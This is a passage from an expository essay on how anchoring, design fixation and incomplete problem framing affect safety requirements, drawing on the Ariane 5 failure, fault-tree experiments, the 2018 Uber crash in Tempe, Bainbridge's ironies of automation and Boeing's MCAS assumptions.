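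Knowing about anchoring helps somewhat. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports that anchors still influenced developers who had attended a workshop on biases, but less than they influenced developers who had not.

### From numbers to designs

Software researchers now use "anchoring" for more than numbers. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65 articles. Anchoring was the most studied bias, with 26 articles, some of which applied the term to any initial information, including an existing design. Its examples include developers who reuse old database queries that don't work in the new situation, and errors that spread from reused work into new work. For designs, "fixation" is the more precise word, because a designer who copies a sensor layout isn't adjusting a quantity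 up or down.

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith ran the best-known experiments on design fixation. They gave design problems to engineering students and professional engineers, and showed some participants a sketch of one possible solution. Those who saw the sketch reproduced more of its features, including its flaws. One problem was to design a spill-proof coffee cup. The instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the sketch had both, and participants who saw it were more likely to use them.

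Later studies found that the effect depends on who is designing and which examples they see. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) cites work in which mechanical engineers fixated more than industrial designers, and common examples caused more fixation than unusual ones. Good examples also led to better designs than flawed examples or none. An earlier product is therefore a sensible starting point if it was good and the new conditions resemble the old ones.

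### "Might" and "shall"

Mohanani and colleagues tested whether designers can fixate on a list of requirements without seeing any example design. They wrote 25 wishes for a health and fitness app. One version called them ideas and used the form "The system might measure calorie intake". The other called them requirements and replaced "might" with "shall". Both versions listed the same items in the same order.

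In the first experiment, 42 postgraduates at Lancaster University had an hour to design the app on paper, each working from one of the two versions. All had at least a year of software development experience, but none had worked on fitness apps. Two judges scored the anonymised designs from 1 to 5 for originality and for practicality, and a third settled disagreements. The "shall" designs were less original (a mean of 2.67 against 3.43) and more practical (3.48 against 2.52).

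The paper reports these differences as Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "shall" design scores higher than a randomly chosen "might" design, minus the probability that it scores lower. Delta was −0.49 for originality (confidence interval −0.74 to −0.13) and 0.41 for practicality (0.06 to 0.67). These intervals are wide, so the experiment is much better evidence that the wording has an effect than of how large the effect is.

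The second experiment, with 34 postgraduates at the University of Oulu, compared the ideas with requirements sorted into five levels of priority. The deltas were similar, at −0.43 and 0.46. This repetition is useful because an author was a judge in the first experiment, while the second used two outside experts. Participants with the prioritised list were also more confident that developers could implement their designs. Their confidence was only weakly related to the judges' scores for practicality.

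A safety engineer may see this as an argument for "shall", since originality is rarely the goal in a braking system. The judges counted a design as practical if it was straightforward and suitable for actual use, and as original if similar apps had nothing like it. Mohanani and colleagues recommend the requirements wording for projects that need a conventional solution. They also warn that their results may not apply to mission-critical systems such as aeronautical software, where regulations and technical limits restrict designers, or to expert designers, who tend to be more sceptical of the constraints they receive.

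The objection is fair about originality, but a safety project also needs engineers to question doubtful requirements and notice missing ones. Mohanani and colleagues suspect that the word "requirement" discourages both, and they list these failures among the possible symptoms of "requirements fixation", but their experiments did not measure either. They also only partly confirmed their proposed mechanism. Participants in the "shall" group did rate the list as more important, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, this rating helped explain why their designs were more practical, not why they were less original.

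One of their proposals, which doesn't depend on the mechanism, is to reserve the word "requirement" for wishes that are important and well supported by evidence, and to record how certain the team is of the rest. The robot's specification could give the source of the assumed car speed alongside the 60 metres, so readers can see whether the speed was measured or taken from a road sign.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

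On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software.

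Part of the software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, and so continued after lift-off. Engineers had introduced this requirement more than ten years earlier, in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. Keeping the alignment running let the crew restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons".

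During alignment, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow in such conversions, but they protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They left the other three, including the horizontal velocity variable, unprotected, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

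This reasoning held on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at first and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. If the variable grew in proportion, a value that used only a quarter of the range on Ariane 4 would have overflowed on Ariane 5. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut itself down. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

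In Zave and Jackson's terms, the units met S, because the specification required the processor to stop after any exception (an error that the program detects while running), and it did. Two domain assumptions in W were wrong. The first was that horizontal velocity would stay low during the first 40 seconds of flight. The second was that equipment fails through random hardware faults, in which case a second, identical unit is a good fallback. A fault in the shared software makes both units fail.

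The project had Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which would have shown that the first assumption was wrong. But the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's requirements and specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the planned flight would have revealed the failure.

The outcome is consistent with fixation, since the team kept a feature of an earlier design that served no purpose in the new one. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board didn't offer a psychological diagnosis, though. It presumed that the team thought it unwise to change working software without a proven need. That rule is sensible because changes can introduce faults too. The mistake was to treat successful flights on Ariane 4 as evidence about a rocket with a different trajectory. A single biased engineer is an unlikely explanation,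 because several contractors had agreed to leave the variable unprotected and the reasoning was effectively hidden from outside reviewers in a mass of documents.

The Board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, and that it include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme would follow all of the recommendations, including switching off the alignment function after lift-off. Old assumptions can also fail when the vehicle stays the same, as when Waymo's fleet grew too large for an early rule for confirming decisions with remote staff.

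### First drafts written by a machine

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, can now supply the first number, first design and first list of requirements. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) studied what developers do with such suggestions. The researchers watched 14 developers, half students and half professionals, work on their own projects for an hour while thinking aloud. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing code or writing a prompt, and labelled each action with any of 15 categories of bias that seemed to apply.

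They linked 48.8 per cent of all actions to at least one bias. The share was 56.4 per cent for actions that involved an LLM (456 of 808) and about 44 per cent for the others. The most common category in LLM actions, at 19.3 per cent, was "instant gratification", for example accepting code because it runs, without checking it. "Suggester preference", or trusting a suggestion because it comes from an automated system, appeared in 12.6 per cent. Fixation was less common, at 76 actions, but developers later undid 43 per cent of them, the highest rate of any category. One participant kept rerunning copies of the same code and blaming the environment, when the problem was a wrong file path.

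These percentages depend heavily on the researchers' labels. Developers reversed 29.8 per cent of the biased LLM actions and 29.5 per cent of all LLM actions, so the label "biased" hardly predicted whether an action would be reversed. Either many labelled actions were harmless, or their harm didn't show within the hour. The statistical tests also treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people. Zhou and colleagues classed 47 per cent of actions as biased when they used the categories of a study from before LLMs were in common use. That study found 46 per cent, so LLMs may have changed the kinds of bias more than the total.

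The study didn't test whether a machine-written draft acts as an anchor, but all three explanations of anchoring suggest that it would. An engineer who edits a draft may stop at the first acceptable version. Reading the draft brings to mind the situations it covers, and fluent, detailed text looks like information from a knowledgeable source. A colleague's draft would have the same effects, so comparing the two kinds of draft would be more useful than testing machine-written drafts alone. A company could do this cheaply by giving some engineers a draft with a 60-metre rule, others a draft with a 100-metre rule and the rest no draft. It would also vary whether the draft appears to come from a colleague or a model.

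Machine-written drafts could be worse in one respect, because if many teams ask the same model for a first draft, they may all start from the same figure. Comparing their answers would then reveal less than it seems to, as with the seven engineers who misjudged the embankment. But a model can produce several drafts in minutes, and some of the 22 developers whom Zhou and colleagues surveyed suggested that LLMs should offer several solutions at once to counter fixation. This would help most if the drafts made different assumptions about the road and its users, since five drafts that all omit cyclists would help a reviewer no more than one.

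## What gets left out when the problem is framed?

A reviewer can check every hazard on a list without knowing how many are missing. To study how well people judge how much is missing, psychologists have used fault trees, which engineers draw in hazard analysis. A fault tree puts one failure at the top of a diagram and sorts its possible causes into branches underneath.

### A car that will not start

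In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later described the experiment, including its instructions and full results.

The tree shown to 93 students had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays belonged to each branch. On average, they assigned 7.8 to "all other problems".

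Two smaller groups of students saw a tree without three of the named branches. The causes of car trouble were the same whichever tree they saw, so these students should have assigned to "all other problems" every delay that the first group blamed on those three branches. The instructions even included a hint that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did the same task.

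| Who saw the short tree | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Expected if they ignored the missing causes | Expected if they allowed for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

If people ignored the missing causes, such as ignition faults, their estimates for the remaining branches would match the full-tree estimates scaled up to total 100 per cent. The first group of students came within little more than one percentage point of those figures, raising the battery's share from 26 to 43 per cent and the fuel system's from 19 to 31.

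Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, though their data suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. On the same short tree, the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the probability that should have moved, and the students about 16 per cent. The mechanics still missed more than half of it, and the comparison is based on 16 mechanics who saw the short tree and 13 who saw the full one.

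The experiment shows that judgements depend heavily on how the diagram is drawn. The expected figures come from other people's estimates rather than repair records, so they can't establish how often ignition systems fail.

A second study repeated the result and found another that matters more for safety. People who saw a short tree thought a failure to start, from any cause, was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A team that leaves hazards off its list may therefore underestimate the total risk as well as the risk from the missing hazards.

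Trained engineers have made such omissions. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, engineers had not physically separated the safety systems' electrical cables, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. These backups, like Ariane 5's two identical units, shared a weakness that their designers had treated as impossible. The researchers chose these cases because they went wrong, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

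### Why the missing part looks small

Researchers have disagreed about why people assign too little probability to "all other problems". One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge a cause as common if examples come to mind easily. The word "ignition" brings to mind faulty coils and worn spark plugs, but people think of few examples when they read "all other problems".

A second explanation is ambiguity, since some causes fit under more than one heading. When the tree has no ignition branch, a driver may still think of a loose wire but put it under "battery". A third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, in which case it is sensible to give a low figure for the rest. The same reasoning underlies the argument that people treat a customer's guess as information.

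Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether availability, ambiguity and credibility explain why people underestimate the causes a fault tree omits. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately had people come up with causes and sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made the underestimation worse wherever the tree's designers couldn't remove that ambiguity. None of the underestimation came from credibility, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like. A warning on the cover that a hazard list is only a draft may therefore do little, since it doesn't bring missing hazards to mind.

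*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who knew more about the field were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust fully. This fits the gap between the mechanics and the students.

In another of its experiments, people who had to come up with more reasons for failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to come up with fewer. Producing a long list felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. In further experiments, this happened mainly with people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more based their estimates on the causes they had recalled. If a manager asks a new engineer for ten more hazards, the list could get longer but also seem complete when it isn't.

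People leave out objectives as well as causes. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to list everything that mattered to them in a decision, then to say which items on a longer list also mattered. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the omitted ones almost as important as those they had listed. A design team listing what a vehicle should achieve for strangers is unlikely to do better than people listing their own objectives.

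Participants in the fault-tree experiments at least had a branch for all other causes and were asked to estimate what share of failures it covered. A driving program also needs a rule for whatever its designers didn't foresee. Uber's program had a class called "other" and treated objects in it as stationary.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an automated driving system that was still in development. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

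The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline of the last six seconds. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going about 44 mph. The system tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor or system failure.

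The car was also inside its operational design domain. In Tempe, Uber allowed testing at night but limited it to mapped, non-highway routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The road was dry that evening, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. None of the domain's conditions concerned what pedestrians might do.

### Why the car did not predict her path

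The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using a typical goal for that kind of object and the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to drive along that lane.

Under one rule, the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from someone's movement that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian.

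Another rule was that whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions it had recorded before the change. Suppose the sensors place something 3 metres from the kerb, then at 3.75 metres half a second later and 4.5 metres half a second after that. The three readings show an object crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second. If the class changes at the third reading, the software has only one position to use, which isn't enough to show movement.

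The two rules combined badly, as the NTSB's timeline shows.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
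| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so the rule that might have predicted her crossing never applied. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a fraction of a second of history, the system still predicted the wrong direction, because it assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along their lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it detected that she was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

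The NTSB writes that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's engineers had in effect assumed that people cross where they are supposed to, which is like assuming that cars travel at the posted speed limit. The median had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

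The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along this stretch in one day in June 2018, although the road has no sidewalk there. An event at a nearby business probably raised the numbers, and the count doesn't show how many people crossed. Even so, people on foot were not rare there. Uber would have found no warning in the accident records, which listed no pedestrian killed or injured on that stretch in ten years.

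### A second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected that a collision was coming, but a deliberate delay took up most of the remaining time.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which braking force builds up or falls away, and passengers feel high jerk as a jolt. In an emergency, the system did not brake for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the computer would check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator in the driver's seat would take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

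Uber said it did this because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car.

If the danger remained after the second was over, the system checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

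Together, these rules meant that, by Uber's own definitions, the computer would brake hard in an emergency for an obstacle in its lane only if the obstacle moved or the software revised its estimate. Otherwise, hard braking depended on the operator. This is easy to miss when reading the rules one at a time. Suppose a car travelling at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) detects an obstacle 27 metres ahead. Stopping in time would require braking at about 7.2 metres per second squared, just over the limit, so the system waits. One second later the obstacle is 7.3 metres away, and stopping would require more than 26 metres per second squared, nearly three times what the car could physically do. The collision now counts as unavoidable, so the system still doesn't brake hard.

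The rule about unavoidable collisions also treated every impact as equally bad. Hitting a person more slowly may have been one of those objectives that people overlook but recognise as soon as they see it on a list. Or Uber might have considered it and rejected it, again for fear of false alarms. After the crash, Uber changed the system to brake as hard as its limits allowed to make an impact less severe.

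### What braking could have achieved

From 44 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, which takes 19.7 ÷ 7, or about 2.8 seconds. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). From the recorded speeds, it was then about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Full braking at the 7-metre limit, applied instantly, would have left it with a speed at that point of

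$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3} \approx 7.8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 17 mph.

With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to their full 7 metres per second squared. After $t$ seconds, the car has lost $2.5t^2$ metres per second and covered $19.3t - \tfrac{5}{6}t^3$ metres. It would therefore reach the pedestrian, 22.3 metres away, in a little over 1.2 seconds, before the brakes reached full force. By then it would have slowed to about 35 mph.

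| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², within the jerk limit | About 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The last row uses the Tempe police's estimate that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the car would probably not have stopped in time. But the calculation shows how much Uber's own limits, rather than physics, made the collision "unavoidable".

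Removing the one-second delay while keeping the jerk limit would have achieved little, because the difference between 35 and 39 mph is modest. At 17 mph, the car would have had about a fifth of the kinetic energy it had at 39. It would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving the woman time to take another half-step or so out of its way.

An earlier prediction of her path would have helped much more. Under the jerk limit, a stop from 44 mph takes about 41 metres and 3.5 seconds. The car was still at least that far from her until about 2.2 seconds before impact, and by then the software had been tracking her for more than three seconds. If it had kept her earlier positions and predicted that she was crossing, the car could have stopped within Uber's braking limits. Most of the lost opportunity therefore came from the prediction rules, and the braking rules removed most of what was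 left. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes.

### What nobody considered, and what Uber left to the operator

Some of these faults came from situations that the designers apparently never worked through. The clearest evidence is the NTSB's remark about jaywalking, though the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, so someone had considered jaywalkers. The designers seem to have missed the case of a pedestrian in the middle of the block whom the sensors couldn't identify consistently. A reviewer could have accepted the rule about pedestrians and the rule about changes of class separately. The danger came from the combination of the two, which a list of hazards with one line for each component might not include.

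Uber did anticipate that its system would fail in some emergencies, and it relied on the operator to handle them. Its procedures required operators to watch the road, keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control when a collision was imminent. The domain assumption was that operators would still be watching the road when a car that nearly always drove itself failed to do so. Designers often get this prediction about people wrong.

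Uber had also thought about the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking and decided to do without it, so it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

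Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also traveling at close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo designed the system to protect pedestrians. The chance of avoiding the crash was probably lower than 17 in 20, but having the system active would have been better than relying on the operator alone.

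Only some of this was incomplete framing. Uber knew about emergencies, false alarms and the Volvo system, and made choices about each. Those choices may have been poor, but more brainstorming about hazards would not necessarily have changed them. The combination of a midblock crossing and unstable classification is a better example of something left out.

### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been looking at the driving system's screen, but phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down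 about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The NTSB also named five contributing causes. Three were Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other two were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. Blood tests on the pedestrian had found methamphetamine, and the NTSB thought that drug use might have affected her perception and judgement.

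That list covers the prediction rules only under risk assessment, without naming them. They belong there because the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known kinds of limitation, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. The NTSB reasoned that a system still in development will have gaps, and that how dangerous they are depends on the safeguards around it, which is why it put the operator first. For someone writing requirements, the order matters less than the fact that any one of several changes, including an attentive operator or a longer memory for positions, could have prevented the death.

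### Fifty thousand earlier trips

By the time of the crash, Uber's test fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles if most of those trips were complete. The operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. All this driving had not led Uber to fix the gap.

One possible reason is that the dangerous combination was rare. A crash required a pedestrian to be crossing away from a crosswalk, in front of a fast car, while the software kept reclassifying her. The software could have made the same mistake many times with people who were safely across before the car arrived, and those errors would have left no crash to investigate.

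Operators may also have hidden the gap. An alert operator who brakes for someone in the road prevents a crash but also stops anyone from seeing what the software would have done. Operators were supposed to mark such takeovers on a tablet in the car, but any record would help only if someone later asked how the car would have behaved if the operator hadn't intervened.

Uber recorded 37 incidents involving its test cars. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, and in two more a pedestrian vandalised it while it was stationary. The test car hit something in only two, a bent bollard in one and, after the operator had taken over, a parked car in the other. An engineer who judged danger by recalling past incidents would have thought of other people's bad driving, not of the test car hitting a pedestrian.

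Slovic and colleagues cite a similar pattern among people who live on flood plains. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that these people tended to treat the largest flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. He attributed much of this to an inability to imagine floods that had never occurred. A long run of uneventful trips can likewise lead engineers testing a car to treat the worst event they have seen as the worst they need to plan for. This problem is separate from how many miles it would take to show that the car is safe.

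## Why do designers misjudge the people who must step in?

Uber relied on the operator in Tempe to act when its software could not, and many automated systems have a similar fallback. Their designers predict that a person will notice the problem, work out what it is and do the right thing in time. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation itself makes this less likely. She was a psychologist writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

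A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. These tasks may have little in common, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone will do them. In practice, operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Physical skills fade with disuse, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect, and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the correction. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over within seconds doesn't have that feel. The process is also probably behaving strangely when they take over, so they need more skill than usual.

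Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and a mass of flashing lights confuses people. Training helps only partly, because simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of.

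Improving a machine can make a domain assumption about its operator less true, because the operator gets less practice when the machine fails less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Her paper draws on earlier studies and doesn't measure how often designers misjudge operators.

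### Predicting work that nobody does yet

Designers also have to predict a job that won't exist until the machine is in use. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, treats their claims about this future work as hypotheses and reports that they are often quite wrong. The most persistent error, which he calls the "substitution myth", is to think that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. For example, once a delivery robot handles ordinary crossings, its remote operator handles only the difficult ones.

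Woods adds that organisations tend to use up any improvement by asking people to do more, or to do it faster. If the remote operator has time to spare, the company will probably assign them more robots. Workers also find ways around awkward designs, which keeps the system running but hides its problems from the designers, who may then blame the occasional failure on human error.

A team can test some of these predictions before building anything. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods examined a 1990s proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and have air traffic controllers step in only for exceptions. They gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher mock rulebooks and a static picture of a future radar screen, then announced that one aircraft had lost its radio and could no longer report its altitude.

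One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once, but others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". Taking only the nearest aircraft would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. Warning the other pilots seemed unlikely to help much because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group never agreed, and ended up with an option that left the controllers with no control over the situation.

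Intervening early would affect many aircraft on weak evidence, but intervening late would leave too little time. Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm doesn't remove this conflict, because engineers typically set its threshold too early or too late. The study had only six participants, too few to show how often real controllers would get stuck. But they had no strict time limit, so the real job would probably have been harder, and other incidents in the same series of studies produced the same conflict.

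### Why a known fault looks obvious

An engineer who disconnects a robot's speed sensor knows why the robot is hesitating at the kerb. The remote operator sees only that the robot isn't moving, and it might be waiting for traffic or have a flat battery. The symptoms all make sense to the engineer, who already knows the fault, but the operator has to work out the fault from symptoms that several faults may explain equally well.

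Psychologists call the difficulty of ignoring what one knows the curse of knowledge. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out familiar songs on a table for a listener. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. Tapping conveys much less than an instrument panel does, so the size of that gap doesn't carry over to engineering. But an engineer watching a test, like the tapper, already knows the answer.

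Test participants may share part of that advantage. A pilot evaluating a flight-control failure in a simulator expects the failure, and may see it without the distractions that would accompany it in flight. Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX left out such distractions.

### What MCAS did

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both were almost new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners. On both flights, a false sensor reading had activated an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

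The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS corrected for this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that pilots adjust, or "trim", to balance the aircraft. It trimmed the nose down when the measured angle exceeded a threshold, but only if a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS activated again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

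The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so one sensor reading too high could activate the system. Such sensors were known to fail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

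Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls. In March 2016, a year before the 737 MAX was certified, Boeing made that aircraft's MCAS more powerful, extending it to lower speeds and raising the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

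### Four assumptions about pilots

In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the investigators list four assumptions that Boeing used when it assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake:

- Pilots readily recognise a movement they didn't command, and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting the failure doesn't take exceptional skill or strength.
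- The pilot acts immediately to relieve any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

Boeing told the NTSB that it made these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. The assumptions were consistent with regulations of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, and with its flight-test guide, Advisory Circular 25-7C. The guide's passage on heavy control forces after a failure reads, "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action".

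Two items on this list began as instructions. The regulation on skill and strength requires the manufacturer to design the system so that an ordinary pilot can counteract a failure. The assumption that memorised procedures "shall be followed" is worded like an airline's instruction to its pilots. Boeing treated both as predictions of what would happen in the cockpit.

Boeing concluded that if MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down, pilots would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which they already had a procedure. That procedure includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches and trimming by hand. In Zave and Jackson's condition, the safety requirement now depended on a statement in W about how quickly pilots would recognise this failure.

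### How the assumptions became a weaker requirement

Manufacturers class each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time, it classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the class for failures that might make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work, but would not kill anyone.

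FAA guidance, in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A, allows a "major" failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. At those limits, a fleet that flies a million hours a year would have about ten major failures a year and one catastrophic failure in a thousand years.

These two figures show how much Boeing was relying on pilots. If false activations happen once in 100,000 hours and a share $q$ of crews fail to recover, crashes will stay within the catastrophic limit only if

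$$10^{-5} \times q \le 10^{-9}, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le 10^{-4}$$

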